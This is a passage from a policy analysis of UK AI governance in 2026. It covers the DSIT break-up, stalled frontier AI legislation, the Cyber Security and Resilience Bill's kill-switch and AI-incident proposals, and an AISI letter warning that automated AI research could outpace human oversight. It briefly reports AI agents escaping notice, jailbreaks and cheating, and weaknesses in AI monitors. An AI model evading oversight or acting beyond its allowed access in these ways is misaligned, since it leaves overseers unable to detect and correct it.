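The case for a powerful unit near the Prime Minister is therefore stronger than the case for abolishing DSIT to get one. Burnham could have put the taskforce in OPMC, given Narayan his seat at Cabinet and left the rest of DSIT alone. DSIT might then have competed with the taskforce for control of AI strategy, but that was a smaller risk than dispersing the department's staff while AI companies were releasing new models every few weeks. Dunlop now treats the change as a mistake that is too late to undo, and asks Burnham to make clear who is responsible for what.

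### What MPs asked and what ministers answered

Onwurah asked for the same thing in a letter to Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy on 3 August (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026). Two weeks after the announcement, the press had published a list showing where each DSIT team would go, but ministers had not confirmed it. She asked whether the list was accurate, when each team would finish moving, when ministers' responsibilities would be settled, and whether digital infrastructure and online safety would still have dedicated ministers. She wrote that the uncertainty affected thousands of civil servants, according to Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

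She told reporters that the idea of embedding technology across government "has merit", but that it could lead to "fragmented policy delivery" and let important issues slip. She also complained that there was nobody to hold responsible. The universities had the same difficulty, as BIST repeatedly declined to confirm who the new science minister was, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

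Onwurah had asked for an answer by 21 August. The three secretaries of state replied jointly on 8 September, 18 days late, and the committee published their letter the next day. On 15 September it questioned six witnesses about the break-up, including Alex Thomas, executive director of the Institute for Government. The committee's notice of the hearing had listed the new taskforce as a likely subject. CNews reported that month that Thomas was most worried about blurred responsibility and the confusion of making the new arrangement work.

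In October ministers replied to the June report on digital government. They could not publish annual figures for what departments spend on digital transformation, because their financial systems do not allow it. They also did not explain who would lead the work or respond to the proposal for a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary, the top civil servant in a department. Onwurah said that the abolition of DSIT had added to concerns about who was responsible, according to her committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (Science and Technology Committee, 2026). The taskforce depends on someone leading this work, because an AI tool is of little use to an office whose records are on a system too old to connect to it. Ministers did promise a plan for replacing such systems by the end of 2026, which would also set up another taskforce.

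## From recommendation to statute: what British law has taken from advice on AI

Advice from the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, AISI or a reviewer such as Matt Clifford binds companies only when ministers or Parliament write it into law. They have done this for a few narrow proposals but not for the broadest one, which is to set binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Labour promised such rules before it took office.

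### The AI bill since 2023

Rishi Sunak's white paper of March 2023 asked regulators to apply five principles for AI, at first without any legal duty. Ministers expected to add a duty to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, when Parliament had time. In February 2024, replying to comments on the paper, they postponed the duty again and gave regulators £10 million to build up expertise. They also conceded that developers of the most capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding requirements, but Sunak called an election three months later without having proposed any.

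Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a December 2025 opinion article in LabourList by a Labour supporter of such regulation, quoted the promise and blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill.

There have been three King's Speeches since the white paper. The one in November 2023 included a bill on self-driving vehicles but none on AI in general. In July 2024 the King said that Labour ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but the accompanying list of bills contained no such legislation. It did include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to a UK government policy paper. The May 2026 speech included the cyber bill again, because Parliament had not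 finished with it, but still no AI bill.

The promised consultation was also delayed. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in July 2024 that it would start shortly. On 21 July 2025 Lord Vallance, then science minister, told peers that the government was still preparing it, according to the record of the debate on Parallel Parliament. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer behind the private member's bill for an AI Authority, said he had hoped to read the consultation that summer.

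Vallance gave three reasons for the delay. He said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" and that a hurried consultation would produce a bad law. But a consultation doesn't commit ministers to anything, and its purpose is to find mistakes before anyone drafts the law. The risk of rushing was therefore a weak reason for not having published one a year after Kyle's promise.

He also said that the government had shown urgency through the Online Safety Act, the Data (Use and Access) Act and the Crime and Policing Bill. Sunak's government had passed the Online Safety Act. None of the three set general rules for how companies develop or test frontier models.

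Vallance's third reason, that AI is a global issue which Britain should handle with the United States and the European Union, was more convincing. The leading developers are American, and more than 150 large European businesses had just asked for a pause in the EU's AI Act. When Viscount Camrose, a Conservative peer, mentioned their letter, Vallance replied that the EU itself seemed to want to change parts of its law. By waiting, the British government could learn from this, but only if it eventually legislated.

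The proposal grew during the delay. The manifesto had described a narrow bill for a handful of companies. The Guardian reported in June 2025 that Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also deal with copyright, and Vallance told peers that the government was looking at a bill that "would go across" different uses of AI. Holmes had pressed him on job applicants whom an AI system rejects without their knowledge, since no regulator is responsible for recruitment. Each addition was reasonable, but settling copyright and hiring in the same bill involves musicians, publishers and most large employers, while a few foreign laboratories alone would have given it few domestic opponents.

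By spring 2026 ministers were emphasising other things. On 3 March Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, told peers on the Science and Technology Committee that her three priorities were economic growth, public confidence (including children's safety online) and better public services (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). On 20 May Kanishka Narayan, then her junior minister, told MPs that the government was making AI development responsible through AISI, a market for companies that test AI products, and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief, a website that reproduces parliamentary debates. Only the last involves rules, which apply mainly to whoever uses a model.

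The Joint Committee on Human Rights renewed the pressure in September 2026 by calling for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On 20 November, ministers declined to commit to either. The day before, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake had led a Commons debate in which he argued that regulation had fallen behind more powerful systems, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, but he still wanted countries to agree on principles first.

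That order is understandable, because a British rule alone has limited reach over American developers. But an agreement between governments doesn't bind companies by itself, so Parliament would still need to pass an Act. Ministers could have consulted on that Act while they negotiated.

### Tools made to produce child abuse images

The clearest case of advice becoming law began with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity outside the bodies that ministers had set up to advise on AI. The charity, which finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, reported in October 2023 that people had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The law already covered realistic computer-generated images of child abuse, but a person could keep or share an AI model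 adapted to produce them without necessarily committing an offence.

The Home Office decided to close the gap with a new offence, which Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced at the beginning of February 2025. AISI set up its criminal misuse team shortly afterwards, so that team cannot have been the source of the proposal. Ministers already had a suitable bill, the Crime and Policing Bill, which they introduced later that month. It added to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI tool for producing child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years.

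The offence covers tools "made or adapted" for this use, which excludes general-purpose image models even if a user could misuse them. It therefore poses little risk to large developers such as Google.

Making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, and the narrow defences did not clearly protect a developer or charity testing whether an AI model would produce them. Companies could therefore build safeguards but could not fully check them. By November 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation's count of confirmed reports involving AI had risen from 199 to 426 in a year. That month, ministers proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let them authorise developers and child-protection organisations to carry out these tests under conditions set in regulations.

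The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 at the end of the parliamentary session that spring. The offence applies to both individuals and companies. The testing provisions allow authorised tests but do not require them, so a developer can choose not to find out what its model can do.

Peers tried to go much further with the same bill. In March 2026 they voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that gives advice on terrorism, or one that the supplier has not assessed for that risk, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Baroness Kidron, the crossbench peer who proposed the offence, cited tests in which eight of ten chatbots were willing to help plan shootings.

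The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, objected that Kidron's offence would criminalise people who had neither intent nor knowledge, and that it would reach only companies based in Britain. Both objections have some force. He preferred a power for ministers to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content, and peers accepted that as well. Kidron's complaint that this power "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection" was also fair. Ministers had been willing to define a crime in detail for specialised tools that no respectable company sells, but they asked for a power to decide later when the same harm could come from products that millions of people use.

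### Copyright and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan recommended making the rules on training AI with copyrighted work at least as favourable as the EU's. EU law lets companies copy material for analysis if they can lawfully access it and the owner has not reserved the right. Ministers had already started a consultation on this in December 2024, a month before they published the plan, and had named a similar opt-out system as their preferred option. The recommendation may therefore not have changed anything.

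More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album, organised by Ed Newton-Rex, in protest against the opt-out. About 11,500 people and organisations responded to the consultation. Of those who used the online form, 88% wanted AI companies to have to obtain a licence in every case, and 3% supported the opt-out, the government's preferred option. The respondents were not a random sample, as artists had far more reason to reply than the start-ups that might benefit. But ministers could no longer claim that the opt-out was a compromise between the two sides.

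Peers used the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about data sharing and digital identity, to press the argument over AI and copyright. Kidron proposed a duty on AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords repeatedly voted for versions of it in May and June 2025, and the Commons removed it each time, once on the ground that it would cost public money. The Lords eventually gave way, and the bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025.

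The text that survived places duties only on the Secretary of State. Ministers had nine months to publish an economic assessment of the options and a report on the use of copyrighted works in developing AI, with a progress statement after six months. When they published the report in March 2026, they no longer had a preferred option. Neither Clifford's proposal nor Kidron's has become law, and the courts have not settled the question of training. Before the High Court decided Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI in November 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

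The same Act did make it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent, including with AI. The Conservative peer Baroness Owen had campaigned for this through a private member's bill, and ministers were cautious before they adopted a version of it. They did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of women and children that users had generated with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. Parliament had already passed the rule, but the scandal probably determined when it took effect.

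### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers drafted the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly to protect hospitals, power companies and similar services from hackers. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that a speaker in a January 2026 debate described a ransomware attack that had delayed 11,000 appointments at London hospitals. The National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, more than double the 89 in 2024.

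The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amends 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the bill extends the regulations to medium and large data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. These organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72 hours. Ministers could also order them to take specific steps against a credible threat to national security. Many of these reforms will need secondary legislation before they take effect, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

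The bill as introduced did little about AI as a danger in itself. MPs and peers tried to change this with a series of amendments:

- In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, proposed that organisations should report incidents involving new kinds of failure in autonomous machine-learning systems, including failures that someone had prevented in time, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records.
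- In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch", an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. ControlAI, a campaign group, and 11 MPs supported him, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.
- In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones brought a similar proposal to the Lords.
- Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

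Sobel's version would have required data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. Ministers would have had to give as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. The main weakness was that ministers could have shut down only data centres in Britain. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had a narrower use in mind, for cases where someone is using British data centres to carry out an attack or develop a dangerous system.

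The government did not endorse it, but in August its National Cyber Security Centre recommended something similar on a smaller scale. It advised organisations that use AI agents to keep a way of shutting them down in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Ignoring the advice is not in itself illegal.

Narayan defended the bill's narrow scope by saying that it covers essential services whose failure threatens lives, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. This is a good reason not to cover every company, but it is a weaker reason to leave out AI developers, because many hospitals and power companies may use the same developer's model at once, even though the developer provides neither healthcare nor electricity.

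The bill survived two events that might have stopped it. It ran out of time before the session ended in April 2026, and ministers carried it over into the next, as Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook June 2026* (2026) explains. Burnham then abolished the department that had written it. James Morris, who runs a cyber security think tank, warned that the bill could stall, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but the culture department took it over and proposed 64 government amendments. A bill already in the programme can evidently outlast its department, whereas the promise of an AI bill had only a few supporters in a department that no longer exists.

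### The October speech and the clause that followed

*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that by early September ministers were considering stronger measures on AI, including powers to restrict access to systems that pose serious risks to national security. In his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

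His speech was much more definite about the government's own computers than about legislation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said that officials had cut the time they took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, and that he and two other ministers would lead an effort to find more weaknesses with frontier AI. On legislation, the government would "explore" strengthening the cyber bill and work out the details with Parliament and technical experts, according to the summary of the official announcement in HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

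Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to this wording. She told ITPro that ministers would only "consider" stronger protections, and that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even a duty to report incidents, which she called the most modest measure under discussion, might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack and not to the company whose model caused it.

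Her criticism was accurate when she made it, but ministers addressed part of it within a week. On 19 October they tabled an amendment creating a new power on AI incidents, to be followed by secondary legislation and consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The secondary legislation had no published date, and companies would not learn most of their obligations until it appeared.

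Accounts of the power differ widely. Smith, who attacked the clause for arriving so late, argued that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, and so come under the inspection and testing powers. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a much narrower power, which lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

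Both writers have reasons to present the clause as they do. Smith opposes regulating foreign developers, and Miller's company sells software that monitors AI agents, so he benefits if readers think the law leaves a gap. Their descriptions are also partly compatible, because a power can cover many companies but apply only after a certain kind of incident. The power's scope in practice will depend on regulations that ministers have not yet published. Until they do, Smith's account probably describes the most that the power would allow.

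The Commons debated the bill on 24 November, so MPs had more chance to examine the clause than Smith had feared, but the debate did not make it much clearer. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident that the clause would cover, and according to Miller he said he might have to write to her, which suggests he had not finished deciding what the clause was for.

Near misses remain the largest omission. Narayan had mentioned them in October, and Spencer had tried to include them eight months earlier, but Miller says companies will report them voluntarily, if at all. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold, told Infosecurity Magazine that even compulsory reporting would achieve little unless companies also monitored their agents. He gave the example of an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to come to light.

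On 30 November Burnham promised to pass the bill. He also said he would table an amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules, according to 10 Downing Street. The bill had not become law by early December. The AI clause is hard to trace to any single adviser. Hackers and escaped agents had shown the problem, MPs, peers and campaigners had proposed several answers, and ministers chose one of the mildest.

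### Advice that regulators absorbed without an Act

Some recommendations need no legislation because regulators can already do what the adviser wants. In March 2023 Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, published a review of digital regulation that the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had commissioned. He recommended that regulators create a joint "sandbox" for AI within six months, so that a company with a new product would not have to approach each regulator separately.

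Ministers accepted the recommendation and provided about £2 million. The work went to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications coordinate. The forum opened its AI and Digital Hub as a one-year pilot in April 2024, after 13 months instead of six. A company with a question involving at least two of the regulators could ask it once and receive a free joint answer.

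The regulators adopted the part of Vallance's idea that required no new Act or regulation. Each could already explain its own rules, so the hub gave only informal advice, without the supervised trials or relaxed rules of a sandbox.

Vallance, a minister by July 2025, cited the hub when Holmes asked how the government would keep the regulators consistent with one another. This was a partial answer at best, because a hub can explain how two existing sets of rules fit together but cannot help a job applicant whose problem falls under no regulator. The DRCF has also studied AI agents. *The Future of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that manages someone's inbox and mistakenly shares passwords or confidential emails, which could break existing data protection law.

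Ministers did propose legislation for the stronger version of the idea, an economy-wide AI Growth Lab. *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* said that the government would include it in its Regulating for Growth Bill. The government therefore planned an Act to relax rules for AI companies while it still had no date for one that would impose them. Part of the reason is that ministers need Parliament's consent to suspend rules that Parliament has made. But the plan shows that a crowded legislative programme was not the only obstacle to an AI bill.

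### Comparing the outcomes

| Proposal | Visible harm | Bill available | Department in favour | Cost to large developers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for frontier developers | Little when Labour promised them | None | Yes, at first | High | No bill or consultation |
| Offence for tools that make child abuse images | Yes | Crime and Policing Bill | Yes | Almost none | In an Act |
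| Authorised testing for such images | Yes | Crime and Policing Bill | Yes | Low | In an Act; details left to regulations |
| Easier AI training on copyrighted work | No | None used | Yes | A saving | Ministers have no preferred option |
| Duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Disputed | Data (Use and Access) Bill | No | Significant | Reports by ministers instead |
| Power to investigate incidents with AI agents | Yes | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Yes, from October | Unclear until regulations appear | In a bill before Parliament |
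| Emergency shutdown of AI systems | Mostly feared | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No | Potentially high | Guidance to users of agents only |
| Joint advice from regulators | No | Not needed | Yes | None | Carried out without an Act |

The two proposals in the table that became binding provisions in an Act both concerned child abuse images. Both addressed a visible harm, had a suitable bill and a department that wanted them, and placed little burden on large developers. Eight proposals are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and the features tend to occur together, so each needs checking against a case where it was missing or did not help.

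Parliament has legislated before any harm occurred, although visible harm makes it easier to pass a law. In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, published 75 recommendations on self-driving vehicles. Parliament passed most of their scheme as the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when no self-driving cars were for sale in Britain. Manufacturers wanted a law because without one they could not easily sell the cars and nobody knew who would be liable for a crash. The attack on Hugging Face did visible harm, but so far it has led only to a clause about gathering information.

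Ministers who add a measure to an existing bill do not have to compete for a place in the legislative programme. However, Kidron's disclosure duty was attached to a bill that the government badly wanted, and she still lost despite the Lords supporting her several times, because ministers had a majority in the Commons. An existing bill is not essential either, since the self-driving scheme had its own bill.

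Support from a department comes closest to being a necessary condition for a recommendation to become a binding rule. Opposition MPs, backbenchers and peers can embarrass ministers into adopting an idea, as Owen did, but no proposal in the table became binding while ministers still opposed it. Departmental support was not enough for the copyright exception, however. Kyle's department favoured it and Clifford backed it, but the creative industries opposed it and had allies in both Houses. AI developers have not needed a public campaign on that scale to avoid binding rules, because they benefit from delay.

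Cost to large developers is the easiest factor to overstate in explaining which recommendations become law. Putting AISI on a statutory footing would cost them little, yet the government has not done so, despite saying in January 2025 that it intended to. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator fine companies such as Google and Meta up to 10% of their worldwide revenue for failing to protect users, and Parliament passed it despite years of lobbying. It took four and a half years from white paper to Royal Assent, under four Prime Ministers. If an AI Act took as long from Sunak's white paper, it would arrive in the autumn of 2027, but his white paper, unlike the online safety one, did not propose a regulator with powers to enforce the rules.

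## Expert warning to the Prime Minister: the AISI letter of November 2026

On Sunday 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham about the growing use of AI to build better AI. Burnham quoted it to MPs the next day, and Downing Street published it that afternoon. Advice to a Prime Minister normally stays private, so this is a rare chance to compare what the government's experts told him with what he then did.

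Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems already do a large and growing share of the research that produces new AI systems.
2. This could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, and could eventually let AI systems develop their successors without people.
3. Current safety methods have serious weaknesses, and nobody has reliable evidence that they will work on much more capable systems.
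4. On the current course, therefore, AI could become more capable faster than people learn to oversee and control it.

De Zoete and Burnikell drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site that summarised the letter in detail.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) explained the terms in a blog post on the same day. Its *Technical primer* describes "AI R&D automation" as the growing delegation of research work to AI. Agents write and run code, repair the software that research depends on and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them, though people still set the priorities and judge the results. "Recursive self-improvement" usually means complete automation, in which an AI system develops a more capable one with no human intervention, and the new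 system then does the same. According to The Straits Times, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

### How much AI research AI already does

In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of its research work. Anthropic had not yet recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

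The average OpenAI researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. OpenAI also calculated that, at the prices it charges outside customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%, as it acknowledged in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. De Zoete and Burnikell conceded that much of their data came from developers' internal estimates. They had little alternative, because AISI tests models but has no right to watch companies build them. METR's October report on Anthropic gives an outside view, but parts of it remain redacted.

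OpenAI's figures also measure how much work researchers hand over to agents, not how much of it is useful. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end presumably counts as much as one that finds an improvement.

Even accurate figures would not translate directly into faster progress. If a project's steps must follow one another, and AI takes over a share *s* of the working time and does that part almost instantly, the project runs 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times at 26%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Anthropic's 26% is a share of tasks rather than hours, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a few remaining human steps can hold back a whole project and why removing them could matter so much.

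De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results on their own could slow progress. Each can create a step that automation does not shorten. If an experiment needs a week on scarce computers, an agent that designs it in a minute instead of a day saves only one day out of eight.

AISI has stronger evidence that models are improving quickly than that automated research is the cause. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February the length of cyber task that models could complete on their own was doubling in under five months, down from eight, and that the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. AISI made these measurements itself rather than relying on the developers' figures. But the improvement could equally come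 from more spending on computers or better training methods, and the measurements cover only one kind of task.

### Whether safety methods will keep up

The claim about safety methods is mostly AISI's own judgement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for substantially more capable systems. AISI had spent three years looking for such evidence, and its earlier reports of jailbreaks and cheating were evidence against the techniques being adequate. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a May report on how oversight of AI could become harder, and tests of the monitors that companies run on their own models.

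A lack of evidence that safety methods will work is not evidence that they will fail, so the strength of the letter's case depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must show that their systems are safe, as engineers must show that a bridge can carry lorries before opening it to them, the letter already makes a strong case for more caution. A developer could reply that nobody can test safety methods on a system that does not exist yet, and that companies have so far strengthened their safeguards as models improved.

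The letter answers that reply, because the danger it describes does not depend on full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems. Mistakes those systems miss could then affect how the next generation of models develops. A company that had kept up with every earlier model could fall behind at this stage without noticing, because the systems it relied on to find problems would be the ones missing them.

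De Zoete and Burnikell also pointed out that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Governments could therefore learn late what the best systems can do. This may be the letter's most important point for legislation, because a law that required testing before a model went on sale in Britain would not cover a model that its developer used only to build its successor.

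The directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" and said they did not know when AI development would speed up or by how much. They concluded, in the passage Burnham read to MPs, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". This conclusion includes no probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the directors think this is likely or only possible, which is a significant gap for a Prime Minister deciding whether to pass a law.

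### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Burnham was already dealing with a different AI problem that weekend. On Saturday 28 November the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) said it had taken services offline because of a cyberattack. Earlier that month the National Cyber Security Centre had told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years and said China was probably the country best equipped to carry one out, according to Smout and Piper in *UK PM Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*. The Bank of England had also warned about frontier models, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for more international cooperation on testing them.

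On Monday Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the DWP attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he also said, without giving a breakdown, that reports of AI-assisted attacks had risen sharply in November. Some of the rise may have come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

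The attack made the hearing more urgent, but it is not evidence for the letter's argument, because hackers can use today's models to break into a department without any AI system improving itself. The two problems also need different remedies, since stronger defences would help the DWP but would not help anyone find out what was happening inside an AI laboratory.

### What Burnham did

The letter was not Burnham's only source. On the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter, he also telephoned Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days.

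The Prime Minister told the Liaison Committee on Monday that the world was approaching a "tipping point", but added that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. That evening Downing Street published his two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

He called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street set out:

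- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in fields such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three address the weak control, secrecy and lack of outside checks described in the letter. None is specific enough to enforce, because they do not identify which models they cover, what counts as an incident or what happens if an independent expert decides that a developer is failing. They also do not limit the use of AI in AI research, which was the subject of the letter. Burnham came closer to such a limit when he told MPs that he wanted human control "at every level" of AI development,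 according to the Associated Press (2026). But a company could claim to meet that aim by having one person approve work that nobody had time to read.

He wants the guardrails to become a "Manchester Compact" between the leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year.

In September, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), Burnham had cited as his model the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles and each country then put them into effect. The comparison shows how much would remain to be done after an agreement. International standards on how much capital banks must hold had no legal force until governments wrote them into national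 rules, and those governments already had bank regulators to enforce them. Britain has no equivalent regulator for AI developers.

AISI promised to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research and risk management. At present developers decide how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. Written standards would at least give outsiders something to measure developers against. Downing Street wanted the details published before the G20 meeting in Miami in December so that other governments could discuss them.

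| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails | Announced only | None yet |
| Manchester Compact | Announced only; planned for November 2027 | None unless governments then legislate |
| AISI standards | Voluntary; drafts promised | Companies may adopt them |
| Request that companies be open and let AISI evaluate their models | Voluntary | Companies may refuse |
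| AISI expertise for other countries | Announced only | None directly |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced; its decisions will bind ministers | None directly |
| Extra £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | Funded in the Budget | None directly |
| Investigation of the DWP attack and reviews of government cyber defences | Ordered; binding on departments | None |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Binding if Parliament passes it | Depends largely on later regulations |
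| Review of whether the bill should cover government services | Announced only; needs an amendment | None |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Announced; due on 9 December | Not yet known |

No measure in the table yet requires an AI company to do anything. The bill is the only one already in Parliament that could, and ministers drafted it long before the letter. The Budget money was also in place by then, and Burnham had promised in September to make AI central to the G20 presidency and seek global standards on transparency and access. Even the AISI standards had a forerunner in the institute's October post on technical practices.

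The letter seems to have changed Burnham's emphasis more than his policy. In September he had spoken mainly of transparency, access and preparation. By the end of November his central principle was that people must always keep control of AI systems, and he used the directors' words to justify it. He also chose to make the letter public, which makes it harder for him to retreat, since any later inaction will look like a decision to ignore his own experts.

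### Who wanted more, and who doubted the warning

Some of the strongest support for legislation came from a company that the law would cover. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed that AI laws include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and ways of managing the pace of frontier development. The first few overlap with Burnham's guardrails, but Burnham presented his as a subject for international agreement, while Amodei wanted them in statute. Amodei has a commercial interest, because a large company can afford auditors more easily than a new competitor can. Even so, the head of a leading developer was asking for firmer rules than the Prime Minister had proposed.

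In September, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had asked for a binding international treaty after two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, proposing a "safety first approach" without a ban on research, LBC reported. Unlike a treaty, a G20 compact would probably be only a political promise.

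Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, wanted Britain to act alone. He told ITPro that laboratories were unlikely to open themselves to inspection voluntarily, and that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Unlike anything Burnham announced, this would be compulsory. But Harvey was mainly concerned with the data that companies feed into their models rather than with who does the research. A British law that dealt with the danger in the letter would have to make companies that sell in Britain disclose how they use models they do not sell, and American firms would probably resist that.

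Few critics appear to have answered the letter's argument in detail. Jones wrote that some people dismissed such warnings as "marketing hype" before AI companies sold shares to the public. This common suspicion is a fair reason to distrust the developers' percentages, but it does not explain AISI's own test results or its doubts about safety methods. The letter itself gives the best grounds for scepticism, since it lists things that could slow progress and admits that much of the data came from the companies.

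According to a Politico analysis relayed by Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek news report, government colleagues who knew more about technology mocked Burnham in WhatsApp messages for calling it "unbelievable" that AI had become so important since July. They were criticising how late he had noticed AI's importance, not the warning.

The United States is the largest obstacle to the Compact. In September Donald Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His administration cooperates with Britain on particular problems, and Burnham announced a partnership that month on using AI to protect critical infrastructure. But it seems less likely to accept international rules that let outsiders inspect American companies, and because the G20 works by consensus, it could block them.

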